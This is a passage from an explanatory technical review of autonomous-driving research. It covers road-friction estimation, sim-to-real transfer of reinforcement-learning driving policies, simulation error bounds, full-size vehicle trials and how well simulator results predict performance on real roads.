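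The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its abstract. It calls the friction experiment a negative result and attributes this to too little wet-road training and a coarse measure of performance. To establish that a policy brakes more gently in the wet, researchers would need to record its deceleration, its speed and the gap at which it starts to brake, preferably for several independently trained policies.

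### Setting limits from a camera image

VLM-CASE uses a camera to identify a slippery road before the car reaches it. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, a neural network that answers written questions about images, classifies the road ahead as dry, wet or snowy and identifies the weather, time of day and street lighting. The system assigns a friction coefficient of 0.8 to a dry road, 0.4 to a wet one and 0.2 to a snowy one, and combines the other answers into a visibility score between 0 and 1.

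These two numbers set limits for a separate controller, which runs 20 times per second. One limit is the friction circle:

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

where aₓ is the acceleration along the road and a_y the acceleration sideways. A car that uses all its grip for braking has none left for steering. Another limit sets the minimum gap to the car ahead, based on the speeds of both cars, the response time and the braking that the surface allows. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the one behind holds its speed for half a second before braking, and the one in front can brake at 8 m/s². The required gap is then about 7 m on the dry road, 19 m on the wet one and 44 m on snow. Poor visibility adds to it.

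The controller uses model predictive control rather than a learned policy. It repeatedly calculates the best series of actions for the next few seconds and carries out the first action. Yang and colleagues say the same limits could apply to other controllers.

They tested the system in CARLA with a lead car that brakes hard to a stop, on dry, wet and snowy roads. The wet road was also dark, with heavy rain. To separate the effects of friction and visibility, they ran versions that adapted to only one of them, with 18 runs for each combination:

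| Controller adapts to | Success on wet road | Success on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94% | 50% |
| Friction only | 94% | 100% |
| Visibility only | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Adapting to friction made a large difference on snow but did not change the success rate on the wet road, where adapting to visibility removed the only failure in 18 runs. Yang and colleagues explain that the car adapting to visibility kept a longer gap because visibility was poor, so it could brake gently when the lead car stopped and had enough grip left to steer. The version that adapted only to friction followed more closely, braked hard and lost its heading in one run. One failure is too few to establish a difference in safety, but the explanation is consistent with gentle braking requiring more distance.

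The camera's task is easier in simulation than it would be on a real road. The vision-language model got all four answers right for 98.3% of test images, but its training and test images all came from CARLA. The friction value for each surface was also chosen to match the simulator. On a real road, the label "wet" would cover everything from a damp surface to standing water, and clear ice might look wet or even dry.

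### Estimating grip while driving

The alternative is to measure grip through the tyres. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that does this continuously. It compares the slip of the rear wheels with the car's acceleration to estimate how much force the tyres can supply. A planner then uses the estimate to recalculate the car's speed and path 50 times per second.

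The controller also checks whether its measurements are still reliable. While a tyre grips well, more slip produces noticeably more force. When extra slip adds little force, the tyre is close to its limit and the formula behind the estimate no longer applies. The controller then stops learning from the data and lowers its estimate step by step towards the minimum. It does this gradually because a sudden drop could leave the planner with no path that satisfies its new limits, for instance if the car is already going too fast for the next bend.

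Zhou and colleagues tested this in simulation on a 2.4 km track. After a short dry stretch, the friction coefficient changed from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and finally 0.4. They compared the adaptive controller with three versions of a standard one, each of which assumed a fixed value:

| Assumed friction | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimated while driving, starting at 1.0 | Finished in 153.2 s |
| Fixed at 1.0 | Crashed after 200 m |
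| Fixed at 0.6 | Crashed after 262 m |
| Fixed at 0.3 | Finished in 202.7 s |

The last row shows the worst-case strategy, since 0.3 was the lowest friction value on the track. It was safe but took 32% longer. The adaptive controller started with the same false assumption as the controller that crashed first, but corrected it quickly enough to stay in its lane. Zhou and colleagues did not include a controller that knew the true friction throughout, so the results do not show how much time the car lost while estimating it. The adaptive controller also had an extra layer that corrected speed errors, which may account for part of its advantage.

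The track rewarded speed, so the car often accelerated and braked hard, which gave it plenty of evidence about its tyres. A taxi in light traffic might drive for several minutes without using enough force to distinguish a wet road from a dry one, so its estimate of the grip could be out of date when it suddenly had to stop. A camera can detect a wet road ahead but gives only a rough idea of its grip, while the tyres provide a better measurement only once the car is on it. Yang and colleagues mention earlier systems that combine the two to respond faster when the surface changes.

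These two systems use programmed equations to apply the friction value, but learning can also help estimate it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a policy that adjusts the friction coefficient in its planner while the car drifts, partly because tyre wear changes the right value over time.

### Caution that the real car does not need

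A policy adapts to the brakes in its simulator as well as to the road. If the simulator models slip but has no anti-lock brakes, full braking on Crocetti's wet asphalt locks the wheels, and the car takes 19.3 m to stop from 50 km/h. Steady braking at 5 m/s² stops the car in the same distance and lets it steer. The policy can therefore learn to brake earlier on wet roads instead of pressing the brake fully.

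This habit does little harm in everyday driving, but it becomes a problem in an emergency. The policy learned it as a sensible response to a weakness in the simulated car that a real car with anti-lock brakes does not have. In the real car, full brake pressure would keep the tyres close to their peak grip and stop the car in little more than 12.3 m. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead and the policy still brakes at only 5 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h.

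SceneFactory could produce a mild version of this effect. The paper describes brake torques at the wheels but no anti-lock system. With those torques, full braking would start to lock the wheels when μ falls below roughly 0.65, which is below the value for its moderately wet road but above the value for snow.

A simulator can also make the opposite error. If it always delivers the full μg of deceleration, as if the car had perfect anti-lock brakes, the policy may learn to brake too late for the real car, which needs more distance to stop. Developers can simulate the car's actual anti-lock system, or they can have the policy request a deceleration and use the same slip controller in the simulator and the car to adjust the brakes.

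## Transferring a simulated policy to a real car

Developers often freeze a policy's parameters before moving it from the simulator to a car. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer, because the policy gets no training on real driving, so any change in how well it drives comes from differences between the simulator and the road.

### Where the simulator and the road differ

A real car may respond differently from the simulated one to the same command. In *Sim2Real-AD*, a team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison moved a policy from CARLA's default car to a Ford E-Transit van. The simulated car's front wheels turn by up to 70°, compared with 38.5° for the van, and its axles are 2.875 m apart, compared with 3.67 m. In the bicycle model, steering at 20% of the maximum takes the simulated car around a circle with a radius of 11.5 m and the van around one of 27 m. A policy that kept using the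 simulated car's steering commands would therefore make the van turn too wide at junctions.

Even small differences between simulated and real sensor data can also matter. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues first trained policies on CARLA maps where all the road markings were double lines. Those policies did not respond to single lines in footage of real roads.

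Delay also differs between the simulation and the real car. The van's computer takes about 27 milliseconds to process each image and choose an action, before the steering or brakes begin to move. Delay lengthens the stopping distance. It can also make a car weave, because the policy keeps correcting an error that earlier commands have already begun to fix.

The last difference is how other people behave. Drivers replayed from recordings don't react to the policy's car, and drivers controlled by copies of the policy share its habits. Recordings also become less useful once the policy drives differently from the recorded human. When a road user first appears partway through a recording, *DriveZero* adds them only if the policy's car is within 5 m of the human-driven car's position at that moment and within about 20° of its heading. This prevents vehicles from appearing in implausible places,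 but a policy that drives differently from the human may meet less traffic.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how wrong a simulator's prediction of the total reward can be, given how wrong the simulator is at each step. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it as

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

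V(s) is the total discounted reward that a policy collects on average on the road, starting from state s, and V̂(s) is the same quantity in the simulator. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, so neither value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in the simulated reward for a single step.

ε_T is the largest error in the simulator's predictions of what happens next. For any state, it limits the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. It ranges from 0, if the probabilities are identical, to 2, if the simulator never predicts anything that really happens. Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the simulator puts in the wrong place.

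1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It appears squared in the last term because an error can occur at any of those steps and affect the reward at all the later ones. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this makes errors in predicting the next state more serious than errors in the reward.

Suppose a policy earns 1 point per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards. It never crashes in the simulator, so with γ = 0.99 it collects 100 points. On the road it has a 1% chance of crashing at each step, so it collects about 50. The simulator misplaces 1% of the probability, which makes ε_T = 0.02, and the lemma gives a maximum difference of

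0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99 points

This is nearly twice the true difference. Lobel and Parr explain that the original proof adds a new error of ε_T at every step, so over a long drive it can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. They instead track how much of the probability the simulator still gets right, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. This gives a smaller bound:

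|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the crash example, it gives the true difference of about 50 points. No smaller bound can therefore hold for every simulator with the same error. The next table shows both bounds as a share of the highest possible reward, assuming ten steps per second and no error in the reward:

| Effective horizon | Probability misplaced per step | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
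|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 s | 0.1% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 100 s | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |

Extending the horizon from 10 to 100 seconds undoes the benefit of a simulator that is ten times more accurate.

### Why the lemma cannot certify a car

A safety case needs far smaller errors than these. Human drivers in the Gigaflow comparison had one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, or about one in 600 million steps at 50 km/h. To show by this method that a policy crashes no more often, an engineer would need a simulator that misplaces less than about one part in 600 million of the probability at each step. The engineer would also have to know that the simulator is this accurate in every state the policy might reach, including traffic situations that nobody has recorded.

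The lemma also treats harmless errors as serious. If a simulator always puts the car 1 cm away from where it really ends up, its predicted states never exactly match the real ones, so ε_T is 2. With γ = 0.99, even the smaller bound then allows the policy to lose 99% of its reward. In practice, the policy would probably correct a 1 cm error at the next step.

*Sim2Real-AD* includes what it calls a transfer guarantee, but the guarantee is loose. One term allows a loss of up to 2R_max d/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward per step and d measures, from 0 to 1, how much observations on the road differ from those in the last stage of training. The policy was trained with γ = 0.98, so this term equals 5,000 R_max d. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the policy's total discounted reward is at most 50 R_max. The guarantee therefore allows the policy to lose all of its reward when observations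 differ by only 1% (d = 0.01). Such formulas help identify which errors matter, but they do not show that a particular car is safe.

### How optimisation widens the gap

Both versions of the lemma describe a policy that stays the same in the simulator and on the road. Training adds another problem because it selects the policy that scores highest in the simulator, and a policy can score highly partly because the simulator's errors raise its score.

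Suppose ten driving policies are equally good on a real road, and a simulator scores each one with a random error, typically about 1 point in either direction. The highest of the ten scores will be too high by about 1.5 points on average. With a thousand equally good policies, the highest score will be too high by about 3.2 points. A more thorough search therefore produces a larger overestimate, even though the simulator's accuracy has not changed.

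Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that exploits errors in the simulator's physics, which makes those errors far more dangerous on a real road. Suppose the simulated brakes act instantly but the real ones take 0.3 seconds. A policy rewarded for fast progress learns to approach a stopped car at 15 m/s and brake late at 4 m/s², stopping with 1 m to spare. On the road, it travels another 4.5 m before the brakes act and hits the car at 19 km/h. A driver who normally leaves 10 m to spare would still stop in time.

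In Lobel and Parr's analysis, the best policy for an inaccurate simulator can fall short of the best achievable real reward by up to twice the error bound for a fixed policy. The bound doubles because the simulator may overestimate the reward of the policy it produces and also underestimate the reward of the one that would have been best on the road.

One remedy is to penalise actions whose consequences are uncertain. Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, do this for a full-size race car. A world model learns from simulated laps, and a planner uses it to compare possible sequences of actions. Several networks estimate how much reward will follow each action. The planner scores a sequence as

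G = Σₕ γʰ(rₕ − λuₕ) + γᴴ(Q_H − λu_H)

where the sum runs over the H steps of the plan, rₕ is the predicted reward at step h, and Q_H is the networks' average estimate of the reward from the end of the plan onwards. The penalty uₕ is the standard deviation of their estimates, and λ sets its weight. If three networks value late braking at 9, 12 and 15, the average is 12 but the standard deviation is about 2.4. Early braking with estimates of 9.8, 10 and 10.2 has a lower average but a standard deviation of only 0.16, so it wins with λ = 1.

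The penalty works only when the networks' predictions differ. If they all learned from a simulator with too much grip, they may all overestimate the grip in the same fast corner. Remonda and colleagues therefore also update the world model with data from real laps, raising its share of the training data from zero to half. They report that the car adapted to an oval track with less than an hour of real driving. In simulation, their method's best laps averaged 97.4 seconds, against 103.1 for an earlier method. Both methods use the uncertainty penalty, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty helped.

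### Fitting the simulator to the car

System identification addresses differences in how the vehicle responds. Engineers drive the car through a set of manoeuvres, record its movement, and search for the simulator parameters φ that minimise

Σₜ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t, φ)‖²

where x is the car's measured or simulated state at time t. The process can be quite cheap. Osiński and colleagues measured only the car's maximum steering angle and the delay before the steering responded. Fitting a detailed tyre model needs more varied tests, including some near the limit of grip.

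A simulator may have errors that cancel out on the recorded manoeuvres, so that it matches them well. A simulated car with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s² stops from 50 km/h in 22.1 m, and so does one with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6.37 m/s². But from 100 km/h, the first needs 82.7 m and the second 74.5 m. An engineer who tested only at 50 km/h could not tell which simulator was right.

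The fitted values also go out of date. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists tyre temperature, inflation pressure, road surface and vehicle load among the conditions that change how a car handles. A simulator that reproduces how an empty van handles on a dry road may be wrong when the same van is full and the road is wet.

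### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation accepts that the exact values are unknown. Instead of training with one set of parameters, it maximises the average result over many:

E_φ[J(π, φ)]

where J(π, φ) is the expected reward of policy π in a simulator with parameters φ, and the average covers the range the developer has chosen.

The evidence from real cars is mixed. Osiński and colleagues varied the simulated images with ten weather settings, two levels of graphics quality, and added noise, blur and brightness changes. The policy trained with less of this variation learned faster in simulation but performed worst of the ten types of policy they tested on the road.

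They also tried varying the car's target speed, steering response and delay. Those policies drove poorly on the real car. A network with memory, which could in principle infer the car's properties while driving, did slightly worse than one without. The team suspected that the variations did not suit the real car, or that the larger network had overfitted to the simulator. In the Tartu study, by contrast, hidden variation in steering and acceleration was necessary to make progress in CARLA. That test moved a policy between two simulators, so it does not show what works on a real car.

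If the range is too narrow, the real car may fall outside it, but if it is too wide, the policy has to allow for conditions it will almost never meet. In the earlier example of a bend with a 30 m view, lowering the minimum friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1, which represents ice, reduces the safe speed from 36 to 26 km/h. A policy that cannot tell ice from dry asphalt may then slow to 26 km/h even when the road is dry. If the crash penalty is small and ice is very rare in training, the policy may instead drive faster and occasionally crash on ice.

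### Simplifying the observation

Another way to make simulated and real images more alike is to remove most of their detail. Semantic segmentation does this by labelling each pixel with a category such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. A real road and a simulated one may have different textures, but both become an area labelled "road".

*Sim2Real-AD* uses a segmentation network and then converts the labelled image into a top-down view. The conversion assumes that the ground is flat. A point on the road that appears at an angle θ below the horizon is then at a distance of

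d = h / tan θ

where h is the height of the camera. The van's camera is 1.7 m above the ground, so an angle of 10° corresponds to 9.6 m and an angle of 5° to 19.4 m.

Small errors in the angle matter most at long range. If the van's nose dips by 1° under braking, a point 19.4 m ahead appears only 4° below the assumed horizon, so the software places it at 24.3 m. An obstacle can seem further away than it is just as the van begins to brake for it, unless the software corrects for the camera's movement.

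These views are rough maps. *Sim2Real-AD* compared them with the simulator's exact views in 200 simulated scenes. The area that both marked as road was 35% of the area that at least one marked as road, where 100% would be a perfect match. For lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the overlap was below 1%. The researchers therefore continued training in simulation with the rough views, so that the policy could adapt to their errors.

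This adjustment helped less than the method's name might suggest. Using the camera-based views, the full system completed 27% of its test routes in CARLA, compared with 20% without the adjustment. The paper describes 20% as well below 27%, but the test used only ten routes, and the full system had slightly more collisions per route.

Simplification can also remove information the policy needs. Osiński's segmentation distinguished only road, road markings and everything else, which was enough for steering. A policy that received only this segmentation drove slightly worse than one that also received the original image. Labelling a wet road only as "road" would hide the wetness that should make the policy slow down.

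### Adapting the network to real images

A developer can instead keep the driving part of a policy and retrain the part that processes images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) do this in three stages in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*.

The researchers first train a teacher by self-play for 25 billion steps. The teacher receives the exact positions of vehicles and lanes from the simulator, so it can use a small network with 2.7 million parameters. They then use DAgger to train a student on images from Gigapixel, a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as strips. The student controls every vehicle. From each situation the student reaches, the teacher drives on in a copy of the simulator, and the student learns to predict the teacher's path.

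The last stage uses pairs of images. One is a real camera image, and the other is Gigapixel's drawing of the same scene. The researchers make two copies of the student. The copy that receives the drawing stays fixed, while the other learns to produce the same path and the same internal features from the real image. It minimises

L_plan + λ‖E_real − E_sim‖²

where L_plan measures the difference between the two paths, E_real and E_sim are the features that the image network passes to the planner, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The planner's parameters do not change, so it keeps what it learned in simulation.

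Rowe and colleagues tested the adapted policies on HUGSIM, which rebuilds recorded scenes as realistic images and lets the policy drive in closed loop. They compared two kinds of planner with versions trained to imitate human driving:

| HUGSIM driving score | Imitation | Self-play and adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that outputs one path | 20.7 | 33.2 |
| Planner that chooses among 64 paths | 35.7 | 38.5 |

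For the planner with one path, removing the feature-matching term lowered the score from 33.2 to 18.5. Also letting the planner's parameters change lowered it further, to 15.8. This is good evidence that careful adaptation preserved driving skills the policy had learned from plain boxes.

The self-play policy did worse than the imitation policy in HUGSIM's hardest scenes, scoring 21.6 against 32.5 with the better planner. Rowe and colleagues found that it often gave way to aggressive vehicles and got stuck, while the imitation policy drove fast enough to get past them. Across all scenes, the imitation policy collided at an average of 5.3 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for the self-play policy.

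The second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, is based on recorded driving and includes starting positions slightly away from the human driver's path. The self-play policy scored 50.1 and its imitation counterpart 48.3, but an imitation policy trained with added examples of recovery scored 54.7. Both benchmarks use recorded data rather than a real car, so neither tests how the policy handles brake delay, tyre grip or people who respond to it.

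Image adaptation also needs real images labeled with object positions, which raw video does not supply. Gigapixel does not represent debris, weather or lighting, so its planner cannot learn to respond to them. The teacher can also use information the student lacks. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student has to learn from identical images that are sometimes paired with braking and sometimes not.

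### Following the path with a conventional controller

A learned policy can leave the details of steering and braking to a conventional controller. In *Sim2Real-AD*, the policy chooses the path's curvature, κ, and the vehicle's speed. The controller calculates the steering angle as arctan(Lκ), where L is the distance between the axles. To follow a circle of 20 m radius, it turns the simulated car's wheels by 8.2° and the real van's by 10.4°. Moving to another vehicle requires new measurements and about ten minutes of tests to adjust the speed control, but no further training.

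The policy also loses some control over the car. In CARLA, adding this controller lowered the success rate from 57% to 37%, even though the policy still had perfect observations. The researchers attribute much of the drop to the controller's slow response to changes in requested speed and its difficulty with sharp turns.

In the Munich method, published in November 2025, a policy first learns by reinforcement learning to follow paths in a bicycle model. A second network learns to predict four seconds of the policy's actions. On the road, a virtual car follows these predictions in the bicycle model, and the controller aims to keep the real car one step, or 0.1 seconds, behind it.

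A standard steering rule keeps the real car on the virtual car's path. Its acceleration is

a_real = a_virtual + 1.5Δs + 1.0Δv

where Δs is how far the real car is behind its target position, in metres, and Δv is how much slower it is going than it should, in metres per second. If the virtual car brakes at 1 m/s² while the real one is 0.2 m behind and 0.1 m/s too slow, the controller reduces the braking to 0.6 m/s². When the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car pauses for a step. When the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

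Moving the virtual car to keep it with the real one can correct moderate errors in the simulated vehicle, but it cannot make up for poor tyre grip. If the virtual car stops just short of an obstacle and the road is too slippery for the real car to do the same, moving the virtual car forward keeps the two together but does not prevent the collision. The Munich team acknowledges that the method may fail when the two cars behave very differently, for example during a drift.

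### Tests on full-size vehicles

Three of these projects tested a policy on a full-size road vehicle:

| | Passenger car, 2019 | MuCAR-4, 2025 | Ford E-Transit van, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy controlled | Steering | Steering and speed | Steering and speed |
| Speed | 15–30 km/h | 0–40 km/h | Up to 15 km/h |
| Route | Nine routes, 2.5 km in total | 1.9 km in a closed test area | Three staged scenes on two streets |
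| Trials | More than 400, with ten types of policy | Results from one run | 60 for each of two policies |
| Interventions | Measured as share of distance, not a count | No count reported | Main policy: 4 in 20 at the stop sign, at most 6 in the other 40 |
| Other traffic | Vehicles and pedestrians | None reported | A car ahead, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian |

The 2019 study, by the Polish company deepsense.ai, Volkswagen and Polish universities, is an early example of this transfer. The policy learned to steer in CARLA from camera images and segmentation, while a separate controller held a constant target speed. The team had built simulated versions of about half the test routes. Training included no moving vehicles or pedestrians, so the safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky.

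The best policies drove a substantial part of the distance without help, but those that chose from a fixed set of steering angles tended to weave. Further training that discouraged large network parameters and reduced random variation in the actions almost eliminated the weaving. Among policies that drove reasonably well, simulator scores did not reliably predict which would do best on the road.

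One error carried over to the real car because it was in the reward, so even a simulator that matched the road perfectly would not have prevented it. The reward encouraged the policy to follow straight lines between checkpoints, and on one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed a kerb. The team noticed this only when the real car also drove over the kerb.

In a test of the Munich method on a paved route, the university's test vehicle, MuCAR-4, followed a path and speeds that a human driver had recorded there. On average, it was 2.9 cm to the side of the virtual car's path and 6.8 cm from its target position along that path, with maximum errors of 18.5 cm and 50 cm. The real car followed the virtual one accurately, but these errors don't measure whether the policy had chosen a safe path.

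The paper claims that the method is robust to changes in road friction, but the experiment did not vary friction. The policy also could not accelerate or brake at more than 2 m/s². A wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 allows nearly twice that, so straight-line braking within this limit would reveal little about wet roads.

### The Ford van

*Sim2Real-AD*, published in April 2026, comes closest to testing decisions about other road users. The van drove on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, on 23 December 2025, following a route recorded in advance. The team compared two policies whose training rewards came partly from a model that judged how closely images matched descriptions such as "clear road" and "collision". For the main policy, a second model also identified hazards over several images. Neither model helped to control the van. The policies completed these numbers of trials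 without intervention and within the time limit:

| Scene | Main policy | Comparison policy |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in four trials with the main policy and 16 with the comparison policy. The researchers attribute the difference to the reward. That is plausible, but they trained only one final version of each policy, and two runs with the same reward could also differ. In CARLA, the adapted policies had performed much more similarly, completing 8 and 6 of 30 drives.

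A separate test with recorded images raises doubts about how strongly the main policy responds to pedestrians. When the hazard detector flagged a danger in the pedestrian scene, the policy lowered its requested speed from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h. Both speeds exceed the van's 15 km/h limit, so this change alone would not have slowed it. The live trials show that the van could stop, and the researchers treat the recorded test only as a check that the policy responds at all.

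The main policy's success rates were between 75% and 90% on the road, compared with 27% in CARLA. The CARLA routes included dense traffic and traffic lights, while the real scenes were short and deliberately isolated, so the higher rates do not mean that the van drove better than the simulated car.

### How far the results apply to public traffic

In the three vehicle tests, policies trained in simulation steered real vehicles, and in the van trials one also responded to a few road users at low speed. These tests provide little evidence about ordinary traffic. The 2019 car drove among other people, but its policy had not learned to respond to them. MuCAR-4 only had to follow a recorded path. The van met one main hazard at a time and usually travelled at about 4 to 11 km/h, which leaves far more time to react than normal city speeds.

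The van's policy also did poorly on new roads. It had trained in a single simulated town, and when the team tested it in four others, it completed no more than 10% of the routes. The original policy did equally badly with perfect observations. The policy needed training on more kinds of road, because better cameras or controllers would not fix this problem.

The comma.ai policies described earlier have steered on many more real trips, but conventional cruise control handled their braking and a human driver supervised them. None of the three vehicle tests compared braking on wet and dry roads, so they cannot show whether a policy that learned to brake earlier in simulated rain would also do so in a real car in real rain.

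The distances are also short. The routes in the 2019 study averaged about 280 m, so 400 drives would cover roughly 110 km, split among ten types of policy. Even if a single policy had driven all 110 km without an intervention, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it needs help less than once every 37 km or so.

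## How well simulation predicts driving on real roads

Road tests of policies trained in simulation have covered too little distance to measure safety, so much of the evidence comes from simulated tests. Those tests support a safety claim only if a policy's results in the simulator predict its results on the road. Developers also defend their simulators by citing realistic images or simulated drivers who move like recorded ones. These features can improve a prediction but don't show that it is right, because a simulator with perfect images may still have the wrong brake delay.

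### What a realism score measures

Waymo has run its Open Sim Agents Challenge since 2023 to compare models of how road users move. Each model receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds. It does this 32 times per scene, because traffic could develop in many ways and the recording contains only one.

The scoring program then estimates how probable the recorded behaviour was under the model. For each road user, it sorts the simulated values of a measure such as speed into bands and finds the share that fall in the same band as the recorded value. The score for that measure is

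L = exp( (1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ) )

where xₜ is the recorded value at step t, p(xₜ) is the share of simulated values in its band, and T is the number of steps. Other measures include acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. The final score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, with extra weight on collisions and road departures. If a car that did not crash in the recording crashes in 4 of the 32 simulations, its collision score is about 28/32, or 0.875.

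Even a perfect model scores below 1. If half of all drivers turn left at a junction and half turn right, the correct probability for the recorded turn is 0.5. A score such as the 0.741 for self-play guided by a model of human driving is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other entries. It cannot be converted into a number of crashes.

The score leaves out much that matters for safety. The program pools the values from all time steps, so a car that brakes two seconds too late can get the same marks for speed and acceleration as one that brakes on time, although its distance to other cars may reveal the delay. The entrant's model also drives every road user, including the car that carried the sensors, so the score doesn't measure how the others would react to an unfamiliar policy that cuts in front of them. It doesn't cover camera images or tyre grip. Rare behaviour also hardly affects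 the average. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one scene in 100,000, a model in which this never happens gets almost the same score as one that reproduces it.

### Running the same policy in both places

A more direct check is to run one policy in the simulator and on the road, then compare the results. Researchers often summarise the comparison with a correlation coefficient, ρ. It is 1 if the real results rise in a perfect straight line with the simulated ones and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The correlation can be 1 even if the results differ, as when a simulator always overstates the gap to the car ahead by exactly 1 m.

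In the Ford van trials described earlier, the policy that drove better on the road also scored higher in CARLA, but the scores did little to predict how large the difference on the road would be. With only two policies, the order would be right half the time by chance. In the 2019 passenger-car tests of ten types of policy, simulator scores did not reliably identify the best of the competent policies.

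*Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a closer match, in which the researchers rebuilt the real test scenario in simulation. They ran the same driving system on the real course, in an ordinary simulator, and in a version of the simulator with camera images from Gaussian splatting. The system consistently failed to finish in the ordinary simulator. With the more realistic images, it completed every run and followed a path closer to the real one. Better images improved the prediction in this case because the system drives from camera images. The results are preliminary and concern a single system, but they suggest that a simulator can also be too pessimistic and lead a developer to reject a system that works.

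*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real J-turns, in which a car reverses, spins round and drives off forwards. Because a failed J-turn can roll the car over, the team used the simulator to choose conditions in which the manoeuvre should be safe. They then tested a real vehicle in those conditions, reversing at about 6 m/s, and compared it with 98 simulated runs.

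The real vehicle went through the same rotation as the simulated one, but comparing their data exposed a defect that was not visible in either dataset alone. The team analysed the shape of the turn separately from its rate, which is sensible because a simulator can predict one accurately but not the other. However, they drove only at low speed and where the simulator predicted the turn could succeed, so the trials provide little information about the simulator's accuracy near the limit of control.

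### AlpaSim and paired tests

NVIDIA has tried to measure how much simulated results add to real ones. Its open-source simulator, AlpaSim, lets a policy drive in closed loop through about 900 scenes rebuilt from recordings. The validation method comes from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*. They use a statistical technique called control variates, which requires paired data: a set of tests run both on the road and in simulation. The standard form of the estimate is

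Ŷ = Ȳ − β(X̄ₙ − X̄_N)

Here Ȳ is the average real result in n paired tests, X̄ₙ is the average simulated result in the same tests, and X̄_N is the average over a much larger set of simulations. β is how much the real result usually changes when the simulated result changes by one unit.

Suppose a car stops behind obstacles in 100 road tests and leaves an average gap of 5.0 m. Simulating the same 100 tests gives an average of 6.0 m, and simulating 10,000 tests gives 5.6 m, so the road tests were evidently a little easier than average. With β = 1, the corrected estimate is 5.0 − (6.0 − 5.6) = 4.6 m. The simulator's 1 m overestimate cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

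The benefit depends on the correlation, ρ, between simulated and real results. If simulations are plentiful, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical random error) falls by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by only a quarter, the same reduction as running a third more road tests. NVIDIA reports that AlpaSim reduced the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83%. By the same formula, an 83% reduction requires a correlation of at least 0.91 and is equivalent to running about six times as many road tests.

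This is a strong result for that measure, although "up to" means it is the best case, and NVIDIA has an interest in promoting its simulator. The method is also reasonably safe, since a simulator with a low correlation adds little but does not badly distort the answer. It still needs road tests, and it cannot easily help estimate crash rates, because if none of the paired road tests ends in a crash, the real result is always zero and the simulated result cannot correlate with it. A high correlation for gaps or lane position in ordinary traffic may not hold on a flooded road, and a new version of the policy may need new paired tests.

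### Whether rankings hold across benchmarks

Most published driving policies have never controlled a real car, so researchers compare them on benchmarks. If benchmarks rank the same policies differently, at least some of those benchmarks must be poor predictors of driving on real roads.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares several measures with eight-second closed-loop scores in nuPlan. Average distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with those scores, and neither did nuPlan's own open-loop score. Pseudo-simulation, which splits the eight seconds into two stages and uses images prepared in advance for positions the car might reach, correlated strongly. It can therefore substitute for nuPlan's closed-loop test with less computation, but both tests are simulated, so the comparison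 doesn't show how well either predicts driving on real roads.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) collects published results for policies tested on both NAVSIM, which scores short plans against recorded scenes, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. The network UniAD scored 83.4 on NAVSIM and completed 16.4% of the Bench2Drive routes, while Hydra-MDP scored 86.5 and completed 29.8%. Hydra-MDP did better on both benchmarks, but it scored only about 3 points higher on NAVSIM and completed nearly twice as many routes on Bench2Drive.

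In November 2026, the research group KE:SAI released py123d_garage v0.2, which includes a driving policy with 68 million parameters and a program that tests it on six benchmarks. The policy uses the same parameters on all six. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), earlier models with fully public training data either ran on a single benchmark or needed separately tuned parameters for each. KE:SAI trained the new policy on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day on eight GPUs.

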